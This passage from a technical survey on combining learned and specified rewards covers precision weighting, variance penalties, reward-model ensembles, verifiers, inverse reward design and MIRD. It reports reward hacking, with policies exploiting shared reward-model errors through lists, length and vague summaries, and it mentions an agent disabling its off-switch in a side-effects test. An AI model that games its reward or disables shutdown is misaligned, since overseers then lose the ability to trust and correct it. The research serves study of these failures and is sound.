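Program Q from the previous section had a learned score of 3.0 and a specified score of 0.1. If both scores have an error of ±0.5, the combined estimate is 1.55 ± 0.35. Its error is smaller than that of either source, even though the two contradict each other. If the assumptions were right, scores this far apart would turn up about 4 times in 100,000. Much more likely, one source is wrong about Q or the two measure different things. The formula can't account for this because $\hat\sigma$ doesn't depend on the scores. Program P, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, gets 0.75 with the same ±0.35, so Q ranks above it.

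A developer could widen Q's error bar to cover the disagreement, which gives 1.55 ± 1.45. But the estimate would still be 1.55, and training that maximises the estimate would still favour Q.

Precision weighting helps if the faulty source has a wide error bar. With an error of ±2 on the learned score, Q's estimate drops to 0.27 and P wins, but with an error of ±0.1, Q's estimate rises to 2.89. A misspecified source can be wrong and still have a narrow error bar, and precision weighting then gives it more influence.

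### Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

The variance penalty uses the disagreement that precision weighting ignores:

$$R_\lambda(x,y) = \text{mean}(R_1, R_2) - \lambda\,\text{var}(R_1, R_2)$$

P has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.0025, and Q has a mean of 1.55 and a variance of about 2.10 (dividing by the number of scores). P ranks above Q only when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.8/2.1$, or about 0.38.

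In the three-outcome example, A and B each have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, while C has a mean of 0.6 and no variance. C therefore scores highest at every $\lambda$, and a larger penalty only increases its lead. If C is missing the warning about a drug interaction, the penalty doesn't help, because the sources all give C the same reward.

Like the minimum, this rule needs scores with a common zero. If the preference model's scores were all 2.9 points lower, Q would get 0.1 from both sources and no penalty, while P would get −2.1 and 0.7. Q would then score higher than P at every $\lambda$.

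Too large a penalty produces rankings that neither source supports. At $\lambda = 1$, Q's reward is −0.55, which is lower than both of its scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no beliefs confined to the observed scores could justify a value below the lowest score. Above $\lambda = 4$, an answer that scores 1 and 0.5 ranks below one that scores 0.5 and 0.5, a mistake that cannot occur with a sum or a minimum.

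Hahami and colleagues also derive a value for $\lambda$ by imagining an adversary who can make the possible rewards for an answer worse, but is penalized by $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the designer's beliefs. If those beliefs are Gaussian, the adversary's best choice lowers the mean reward by the variance divided by $2\beta$, so $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. If $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty, a value of 0.01 makes $\lambda$ equal to 50, and a disagreement of only ±0.1 lowers the reward by half a point.

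The pessimism comes from the adversary, not from Bayes' rule, so a designer who wants caution has to add it deliberately. Suppose an answer's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and $\beta = 1$. Under KL-penalised training, the best policy's weight on an answer grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Averaging those weights over the uncertainty makes this answer as attractive as one with a known reward of 1.43, which is above its mean of 1. The adversarial calculation gives an equivalent reward of 0.57.

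Estimating the variance is hard too. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five reward models has a typical error of about 71% of the variance itself. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 models.

### Ensembles whose members share errors

Coste and colleagues had tested ensembles against a simulated true reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

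These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like their training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to pick the best of 64 summaries. The model that picked the summaries gave them an average score of 2.88, while models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63 and models from other runs gave them 2.35. So models that shared a pretraining run also shared some of their overestimates.

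Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles of five that also differed in their pretraining seed. The policy generated 64 candidates for each summary and 32 for each dialogue reply. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the starting policy, based on scores from a larger reward model. These results are for the largest ensemble members.

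| Reward models | Summaries: mean | Mean minus std | Minimum | Dialogue: mean | Mean minus std | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | – | – | 77.9% | – | – |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than discounting for disagreement, which did slightly worse than taking the plain mean. With the smallest reward models, however, subtracting the standard deviation did better than the mean on summaries, at 73.1% compared with 72.1%.

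Reinforcement learning took the policy further from its starting point and caused clear reward hacking. With the smallest reward models on summaries, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score given by the larger reward model. The score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. With that ensemble's standard deviation subtracted, the score still fell from −0.25 to −0.96. These figures may understate the problem, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. A language model judge that was not trained on this data found more hacking.

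The hacks that remained were ones that every reward model in the ensemble favoured. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue answers contained lists. After training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source.

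Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move to answers where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their scores then vary little, so the penalty is small.

Adding more models wouldn't fix this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem about reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As their number $n$ grows, the true reward from optimising their mean approaches the true reward from optimising the process's average reward model, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ensemble therefore approaches the best result if that average model is right, but any bias in the average model remains, and optimisation magnifies it. Under the best policy for a KL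 penalty of 0.5, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its probability relative to a correctly scored answer by $e^2$, or about 7. With a penalty of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

### Uncertainty estimates from one reward model

Keeping several large reward models in memory is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, get an estimate from one. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers $e(x,y)$, its last-layer features, and the score is a weighted sum of these. The estimated uncertainty is

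$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \kappa I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the answers in the preference data, $\kappa I$ keeps the matrix invertible, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose there are two features and $\kappa = 1$. If 99 training answers have only the first feature and three have only the second, each at strength 1, the diagonal of $M$ is 100 and 4. A new answer with only the first feature then has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, and one with only the second has $0.5b$.

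Zhang and colleagues derive the formula for an infinitely wide network and leave out a constant error term. In their experiments, the uncertainty still rose as the reward model's scores drifted from those of a larger model standing in for the true reward. An ensemble of three smaller reward models of similar total size tracked the drift less well on summaries.

The formula doesn't account for errors in the labels. Apart from the constant $b$, it depends on which answers people compared, not on which ones they preferred. If annotators consistently favour flattery, adding their comparisons lowers the uncertainty for flattering answers. The formula also doesn't account for distinctions that the features don't capture. If an answer giving the true distance to an airport and one giving a false distance have the same features, they get the same score and the same uncertainty.

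Subtracting this uncertainty from each answer's score worked better than ordinary PPO, winning 50% of comparisons on summaries and losing 30%, as judged by GPT-4 and human labellers. But this method considers the worst case for each answer separately, so it can treat the same feature as bad in one answer and good in another. Zhang and colleagues' main method, AdvPO, avoids this contradiction by using a single set of last-layer weights for all answers. It chooses the weights, within the range that the data allow, that make the policy's average score lowest relative to a set of reference answers. AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18%. Some of this advantage came from the reference answers, since AdvPO had a smaller lead, 55% to 39%, over a version of PPO that also used them. On a noisier dialogue dataset, AdvPO beat PPO by 31% to 20%, with the rest tied.

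Bayesian reward models estimate uncertainty from a probability distribution over the model's weights. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes using the spread of this distribution as a penalty in reinforcement learning. When only the last layer is Bayesian, the reward for each answer has a Gaussian distribution, which suits the variance penalty exactly. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead trains a reward model to output a mean and a spread for each answer. It computes an answer's uncertainty by comparing its mean and spread with those of recent answers, then subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the reward. Both estimates depend on the model's assumptions. If a Bayesian model assumes annotators reward quality when they actually reward length, more data makes it more certain of the wrong weights. Hahami and colleagues add that the usual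 training on pairs gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which makes the estimates less accurate.

Penalising distance from familiar data responds more directly to Eisenstein and colleagues' finding. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features lie far from those of the model's answers before reinforcement learning, relative to how much each feature normally varies. This can lower the score of an unfamiliar answer that every reward model overrates. But distance doesn't measure quality, so the method also penalises an original and correct proof and misses a fluent false statement in a familiar style. Staying close to familiar data early on also doesn't guarantee safety later, since *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data can increase reward hacking when the model later learns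 from its own answers.

### Confident mistakes

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states that such penalties need the expected error in the reward to be no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Singha's method discounts rewards when members of an ensemble disagree or when annotators do. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on small grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators. Eisenstein and colleagues' results show that the assumption can fail for language models, since the members of their ensembles agreed in overrating some answers.

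Instead of penalising uncertain comparisons, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send them to a more expensive language model judge. This was more accurate than sending randomly chosen comparisons at the same cost. A good answer doesn't lose points merely for being unusual, but errors the reward model makes confidently never reach the stronger judge.

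*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors get through in this way. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 as safe with at least 93% confidence. It did not confidently flag any response labelled safe as harmful. Two other safety classifiers also confidently missed about half of those 30. For one of them, independent errors would have produced only about three shared misses. Raising the threshold to 99% cut the confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but 63% of all responses would then have needed a second opinion.

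Lee and colleagues then trained two language models on Jev's probabilities. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, but usually more slowly than the harm Jev caught, so it made up a growing share of the harm that remained. The amount rose in both runs where they replaced the probability with a pass-or-fail reward. A stronger judge might not have helped much, because the best language model judges caught at most one of ten confident misses that people identified late in training.

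### Mixing learned scores with rules

Recent methods that combine a reward model with rules mostly don't discount the learned score where it is uncertain. *AutoRule* (2025) has a language model check each answer against a list of rules, and adds the share of rules satisfied to the reward model's score. The only other term is a KL penalty, so an uncertain learned score counts as much as a reliable one.

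*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) combines a mathematics verifier with a reward model. The verifier determines which of two ranges an answer's reward falls in, and the reward model ranks answers within each range. The method also weights prompts by how much the reward model's scores vary across their answers. A prompt with widely spread scores can count up to four times as much as one with similar scores, whereas a variance penalty lowers the reward as variance rises. On test problems whose answers are hard to verify, Qwen3-4B scored 66.3 after training on the combined reward, compared with 57.1 for the verifier alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

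A variance penalty compares several scores for the same answer, where a wide spread suggests an error. Tao and colleagues instead compare one model's scores for several answers. A wide spread there may mean that some answers are much better than others or that the reward model greatly overrates one of them, and the spread alone doesn't show which.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, also give more weight to rewards with a wider spread across answers, which looks like precision weighting in reverse. Their method first standardises each reward within the group, as MO-GRPO does, and then multiplies its weight $w_k$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The two steps cancel, leaving

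$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}, \qquad R = \sum_k w_k R_k$$

This is the GRPO advantage for an ordinary weighted sum with a different denominator, so it ranks the answers in a group exactly as GRPO does but changes the size of the step. With two equally weighted rewards of equal spread, the advantage is as large as GRPO's if the rewards rank the answers identically, and half as large if their correlation is −0.5. So DVAO discounts disagreement between the rewards, but for a whole group of answers at a time. On mathematics with a length limit, Qwen3-4B averaged 42.2% accuracy when trained with DVAO, compared with 39.0% with GRPO on the sum, and more of its answers stayed within the limit. Both rewards were rules, so the result doesn't show how the method handles errors in a learned reward.

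### Whether a specified reward can have an error bar

A formula that counts tokens makes no measurement error. If a developer therefore sets its $\sigma$ to zero, its precision is infinite, and precision weighting gives the learned reward no weight. The formula takes over because the developer has treated exactness as reliability. The developer can avoid this by choosing a larger $\sigma$, but that is the same as choosing a weight. For example, setting $\sigma$ to 0.5 for the preference model and 1 for the length formula weights them four to one.

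An error bar is somewhat easier to justify for unit tests. If Q's ten tests were a random sample of all the tests someone might write, passing one of them would give a score of 0.10 ± 0.09. But the same formula gives an estimated error of zero for a program that passes all ten, which is the case where a missing test does the most harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews research showing how much such tests can miss. Giving the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured success by up to 19 to 29%.

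Researchers can measure a verifier's error rates directly when they have correct answers to compare against. On 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check, one verifier in Tao and colleagues' comparison accepted no wrong answers but rejected 31.6% of correct ones. About half of the answers were correct, so a pass meant that the answer was right, while a fail left about a 25% chance that it was. Only the fails were uncertain, so a symmetric ± around the score would misrepresent the uncertainty. The uncertainty also depends on how often the policy answers correctly. If only a tenth of the answers had been correct, a failed one would have had about a 3% chance of being right. The reward model in the same comparison, with its most lenient threshold, accepted 91.7% of correct answers and 46.4% of wrong ones.

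An average error rate is also a poor guide to what optimisation will do. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, conclude that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. In one experiment they describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. A Llama model, however, collapsed with 30% reversed. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on their arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

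The error rate can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A developer who wants an error bar for a verifier therefore has to keep measuring the verifier's error rate on the policy's current answers, which requires a more trusted check.

Even a current error rate covers only mistakes in applying the criterion. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. In medical training runs with rubrics, a weak judge gave more and more undeserved credit as training went on. A strong judge didn't, but even then, judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge made fewer errors in applying the rubric,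 but the rubric still rewarded the wrong things.

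## Keeping a range of possible rewards instead of one

Adding scores, taking the lower one, and discounting for uncertainty all reduce the sources to one number per answer before training. If the sources disagree because one of them is wrong, that number doesn't show the disagreement. The alternative is to keep a range of candidate rewards, with a probability for each. The system can then act freely where the candidates agree, and hold back or ask where they don't.

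### A written reward as evidence

People who write a reward usually try it out in the situations they have in mind and adjust it until the behaviour looks right. It is therefore good evidence about what they want in those situations and weak evidence about any others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this observation into a probability model. Let $w$ be the true weights on a set of measured features and $\tilde w$ the weights that the designer wrote down. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the feature expectations of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. Then

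$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over every reward the designer could have written, and $\beta$ is the designer's assumed skill. With $\beta = 2$, the designer is about 7.4 times as likely to write one reward as another if the behaviour it produces is worth one point more to them. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w$.

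In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map has dirt and grass but no lava, so $w^\top\tilde\phi$ and $Z(w)$ are the same for any two candidate rewards that differ only in their penalty for lava. Alice's written reward is therefore no evidence for one over the other, even if it gives lava a weight of zero.

Knowing this is useless to a robot that simply maximises the average reward over the range, because that is the same as planning with the average weights. If the plausible weights for lava run evenly from −10 to 10, their average is 0 and the robot drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it choose the route that maximises

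$$\sum_t \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

where the $w_i$ are samples from the range and $\phi(s_t)$ lists the features of the square reached at step $t$. A lava square now counts as −10, so the robot goes round it. Like any worst-case rule, this one needs a common zero. The best choice in their tests was to measure every candidate relative to the average features of the behaviour in training.

The training maps had no lava, while lava covered 5% of the squares in the test maps. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. It also did well when it saw only 50 raw measurements per square and Alice had fitted her reward to samples of the terrains other than lava. Every method did worse when the reward instead used the output of a terrain classifier. A robot that took the reward literally was fairly likely to find at least one lava square that the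 classifier had labelled as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference problem because it had to use a reward based on the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. In another version, two sensors had always agreed in training but disagreed about some squares in the test. The literal robot could go to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected.

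A robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will avoid good things too, such as a pot of gold. The method also fails if the initial range contains nothing close to the true reward.

### When the evidence conflicts

The usual way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if a given reward is the true one. Ratner and colleagues did this with rewards people had written for separate environments, then planned with the mean of the resulting range. Their method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, so that each reward filled gaps left by the others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that if two data sources leave different ambiguities about the reward, and neither is simply more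 informative than the other, then having both leaves less ambiguity than having either alone.

Multiplication goes wrong when a source is misspecified. Suppose Alice's assistant has three theories about what she wants from a flight, and these are the likelihoods:

| Theory | Her stated wish for speed | Her cheap past bookings | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants speed | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 3% |
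| She wants a low price | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 3% |
| She only wants a window seat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 93% |

The assistant ends up 93% sure of a theory that neither source supports. Each source gives almost no probability to the other's most likely theory, so a theory that is unlikely under both, but not nearly ruled out by either, ends up with the highest probability. This is the same kind of failure as a new optimum, but in the system's beliefs rather than its actions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that a system in this position should fall back on a broader range of theories that still includes those supported by each source.

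### Four properties of a good range

They set out four properties that such a range should have. Two of them protect against errors in the sources. If each source has a few wrong weights, in different places, the range should include every *mix-and-match* reward, which takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. If each source has the wrong rate of exchange between two features, and the true rate lies in between, the range should include the rates in between. For Alice's flights, the sources value an hour at 9 dollars and at 1/9 of a dollar. The nine-hour flight is best if she values an hour at less than 25 cents, the five-hour flight up to \$1.33, the two-hour flight up to \$3, and the one-hour flight above that. A range that covers all the rates in between keeps all four flights as options until the assistant has asked her.

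The third property is that the range should be informative where the sources agree. For example, if both sources would have a household robot use soap on the dishes, the robot shouldn't have to ask whether to use it. The strong form requires that if the best behaviours under the two sources' rewards have the same amount of some feature, the best behaviour under every reward in the range has that amount too. The medium form requires this only when the two behaviours match on every feature. The weak form requires it only when every mix-and-match reward also leads to that same behaviour.

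The fourth is balance: the range should lead to each source's behaviour about equally often, so that a source with bigger numbers doesn't dominate.

No method can always satisfy all four properties if the third must hold in its strong form. Suppose one source gives 3 points for cake and 1 for pasta, while the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. A cook with limited flour makes cake under the first and toast under the second, but never pasta. The strong form of the third property therefore rules out any reward that leads to pasta. But one of the mix-and-match rewards combines the second source's zero for cake with the first source's zero for toast, so it rewards only pasta. A designer has to choose between trusting the behavior the sources agree on and allowing for errors in their individual weights.

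### Mixing behaviour instead of weights

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), trusts the behaviour. It builds the range one reward at a time:

1. Draw a mixing proportion $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs, each of which follows source 1's best behaviour with probability $b$ and source 2's otherwise.
3. Infer a single reward that explains all the runs, as if one person had produced them.
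4. Add that reward to the range and start again with a new $b$.

The third step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The version in MIRD assumes that people usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the difference between actions is small. A setting $k$ controls how rare these mistakes are. An agent that pursues the fitted reward with the same $k$ produces the same feature expectations as the runs.

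The first theorem follows almost at once. Write $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the feature expectations of the two sources' behaviours. The simulated runs average $bF_1 + (1-b)F_2$ by construction, and the inferred reward reproduces that average. So for every reward $\theta$ in the range,

$$F_\theta = bF_1 + (1-b)F_2 \quad \text{for some } b \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1$$

The resulting behaviour always lies between the behaviours of the two sources. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ have the same amount of a feature, every mixture has that amount too, so MIRD satisfies the strong form of the third property. The proof assumes that the runs match each source's average exactly, which in practice takes many runs.

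The second theorem concerns the true reward. Suppose it is a weighted sum of the same features, with weights $\theta^*$. The true return from following any reward in the range is then

$$\theta^{*\top}F_\theta = b\,(\theta^{*\top}F_1) + (1-b)\,(\theta^{*\top}F_2)$$

The true return from pursuing a reward in the range is a weighted average of the true returns from pursuing each of the two sources, so it is never lower than the worse source's return.

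### MIRD on the three outcomes and the flights

In the three-outcome example, A has features (1, 0, 1) and B has (0, 1, 1), so every mixture of A and B has the third feature in full. C has none of it, so no reward in the range can lead to C. An agent that makes occasional mistakes would still sometimes pick C (about 2% of the time at $k = 10$), but it would do so just as often under either source alone.

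An even mixture of A and B looks roughly like the behaviour of someone who cares only about the third feature. If that feature is the drug interaction warning, MIRD can infer a reward for it because both sources' best answers include it, even though neither source scores it. But MIRD still excludes C when the third feature is the unnecessary sentence repeating the question, although C is then a sensible compromise.

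The same happens with Alice's flights. One source leads to the one-hour flight for \$9 and the other to the nine-hour flight for \$1. The dollars and hours add up to 10 for both flights, so they add up to 10 in every mixture of the two. The five-hour flight adds up to 7 and the two-hour flight to 8, so no mixture can include them. If Alice minds a dollar exactly as much as an hour, MIRD leaves her 3 points worse off than the five-hour flight, which the sum of the two rewards would choose.

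The reward that MIRD infers here is also strange, because it must rank the two middle flights below the two extreme ones to explain an even mixture of the extremes. If dollars and hours are the only features, a weighted sum can do this only by giving points for spending more and for flying longer. This does no harm among these four flights, but if a new airline offered a 12-hour flight for \$12, an agent with this reward would book it. Both theorems apply only to the environment in which MIRD simulated the behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues advise that a range meant for a new environment should contain the true reward, not just one that produces the same behaviour.

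### Acting without closing off options

An agent with a range of rewards can protect itself by avoiding steps that would make some of them impossible to satisfy later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a penalty for such steps called *attainable utility preservation*. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that an agent in state $s$ could still earn under reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

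$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Turner and colleagues used randomly generated rewards for the $Q_i$. Breaking a machine lowers what the agent could achieve under many different rewards, probably including the true one. In one small grid world, five random rewards were enough to prevent the unwanted side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later reported similar protection in larger environments with one random reward.

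Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random rewards with samples from their range and made two other changes. They counted only losses, and they applied the penalty when the agent chose each action instead of building it into the reward:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \Big[Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r \max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\Big]$$

The agent can then begin a plan that would close off an option, and stop just before the step that closes it off. Suppose it has dough, and the range is split evenly between two reward functions, one that gives 1 for cake and one that gives 1 for toast. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.98. Baking the cake now earns 0.5 on average, while waiting is worth 0.49. But baking also gives up toast, an average loss of 0.49, so its score is $0.5 - 0.49\lambda$. The agent waits whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.02.

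Turner and colleagues had already found a drawback to counting only losses. In one of their tests, the agent had to let someone switch it off. Disabling the off-switch increases what the agent can achieve under nearly every reward, so a penalty on any change in what it can achieve discourages this, but a penalty on losses alone does not. Their losses-only version failed that test and passed the other four. The failure would matter for an agent that people need to be able to stop, though it doesn't in a simulated kitchen.

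### Seven methods in a small kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven ways to build a range of rewards, including MIRD and a variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features". MIRD-IF simulates behaviour for every mix-and-match reward, not just the two source rewards, and then infers rewards from mixtures of that behaviour, as MIRD does.

| Method | Form of agreement it preserves | Includes mix-and-match rewards | Covers rates of exchange in between | Balanced |
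|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum alone | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian around the average | none | yes | yes | no |
| All weighted averages of the sources | medium | no | no | roughly |
| All weighted averages of mix-and-match rewards | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Mix-and-match rewards, equally likely | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

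They then gave each range to the option-preserving agent in their cooking simulation, where the agent could also turn flour directly into pasta. With the cake, toast and pasta rewards described above, the agent made dough when given MIRD's range, since every reward in that range led to either cake or toast. It kept the flour when given a range from any of the four methods that include mix-and-match rewards, because one of those rewards led to pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues scored this test twice, counting keeping the flour as right if single weights might be wrong, and making dough as right if the sources' shared behaviour deserved trust.

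Only one of the tests combined a learned reward with a specified one. The learned reward came from Shah and colleagues' method for inferring preferences from the state of a room. The kitchen already had a cake in it, so the learned reward gave cake about 0.1 points, while the specified reward gave it 1. Six of the methods led the agent to bake another cake. The Gaussian method did not, because its distribution for the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left about a 22% chance that cake was bad, although both rewards for it were positive. Since the two rewards agreed, the test doesn't show how MIRD handles a conflict between a learned and a specified reward.

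In the test for balance, one source gave toast more points than the other gave cake, so summing the rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF let toast dominate least often, with MIRD doing slightly better. Three of the mix-and-match rewards for these sources give points to something, and two of those three lead to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF both sometimes made the agent do nothing. When every simulated run made toast, the inferred reward could penalise cake and dough, and the agent then avoided making dough.

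In exchange for its extra robustness, MIRD-IF loses the guarantee. If Alice likes cake and toast equally and doesn't care for pasta, either source alone would serve her perfectly, but a reward in MIRD-IF's range can lead to pasta. A difference in units alone can also cause trouble. Suppose one source gives two features weights of 1 and 1, and the other gives them 10 and 10. Both prefer an outcome with one unit of each feature to an outcome with 1.5 units of the first and none of the second. The mix-and-match reward with weights of 10 and 1 scores these outcomes 11 and 15, reversing the ranking both sources share. The number of such rewards also doubles with every feature on which the sources differ, so 20 such features give about a million rewards.

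### What the guarantee leaves out

The second theorem covers an agent that picks one reward from the range and follows it. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed the range for an agent that maximises the average reward, and the average of several rewards needn't be in the range. Suppose the mixing proportion is always close to 0 or 1, so that each set of runs shows only A or only B. The source rewards explain those runs perfectly. If the range consists of just these two in equal shares, the average reward is their equally weighted sum, so the agent picks C. Rewards inferred from a real mixture of A and B favour the third feature, so enough of them would change the agent's choice, but neither theorem gives the number required.

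The option-preserving penalty helps with this only if the agent can wait. If the agent has to answer now, the penalty increases C's lead. Compared with keeping both options open, choosing A gives up everything under source 2, an average loss of 0.5, while choosing C gives up 0.4 under each source.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that tossing a coin and following one of the two sources has the same worst case as MIRD. For a language model, that would mean training one version on each source and sending each prompt to one of them at random. The average true reward would lie between those of the two versions, and no inverse reinforcement learning would be needed. Unlike the coin toss, MIRD gives an agent a range of possible rewards, which it can use to notice disagreement and decide to stop and ask.

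The guarantee is of little use if both sources are bad. If both favour flattery, every reward in MIRD's range leads to flattery, and the agent won't ask about it because the range contains no disagreement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recognise this as a drawback of being informative where the sources agree.

The guarantee is weakest for the combination developers use most often, a main task with an auxiliary reward. MIRD assumes that following either source alone produces nearly ideal behaviour for some task. That is reasonable when both sources are attempts to describe what Alice wants from a flight. But a model that follows only a brevity reward writes as little as possible, and one that follows only a format reward can put any wrong answer in the right box. A guarantee of doing no worse than the worse source therefore still allows a wrong answer a few tokens long. The range might not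 even include correct and concise answers, for the same reason that it doesn't include the five-hour flight.

### Asking when the answer is worth it

Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected a range of possible rewards to be useful for deciding which questions to ask, but they didn't test this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) had already extended inverse reward design by choosing questions that narrow down the true reward.

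In the example of Alice's flights, the assistant can calculate how much a question is worth. Suppose the two sources are equally likely to be right. The five-hour flight has a penalty of 47 points under one and 23 under the other, and its average of 35 is the lowest of the four flights. If the assistant asks Alice first, it can book the best flight for whichever source is right, and the penalty is 18 either way. Her answer is therefore worth 35 − 18 = 17 points, and the assistant should ask if the penalty for interrupting her is less than 17.

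Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language model assistant that does this calculation. It lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a benchmark of household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also did about 6 points better than one that always asked. It often acted straight away when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

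These results support acting on a range of possible goals, but they don't support any particular way of building that range from conflicting rewards. The assistant was uncertain because the requests were vague, and another language model estimated how well each action would satisfy each possible goal.

### Why MIRD has stayed in toy settings

Each reward in MIRD's range requires a new round of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected to take too much computation to be practical in realistic environments. Their version also needs a list of all possible states, a model of how actions change them, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. There is no agreed list of features for a language model's answers. If the list leaves out drug warnings, MIRD can match the sources on every listed feature and still fail to preserve the warnings.

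Later work has scaled up parts of the idea. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant that doesn't know its user's goal in an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Earlier studies had around ten or fewer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback and combined them in an ensemble. *MAVRL* (2026) learns one range of rewards from several kinds of feedback, without anyone having to weight them. But each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, and a misspecified likelihood could distort the result, as in the example of Alice's window seat. Unlike MIRD, none of these methods mixes the behaviours that the sources produce.

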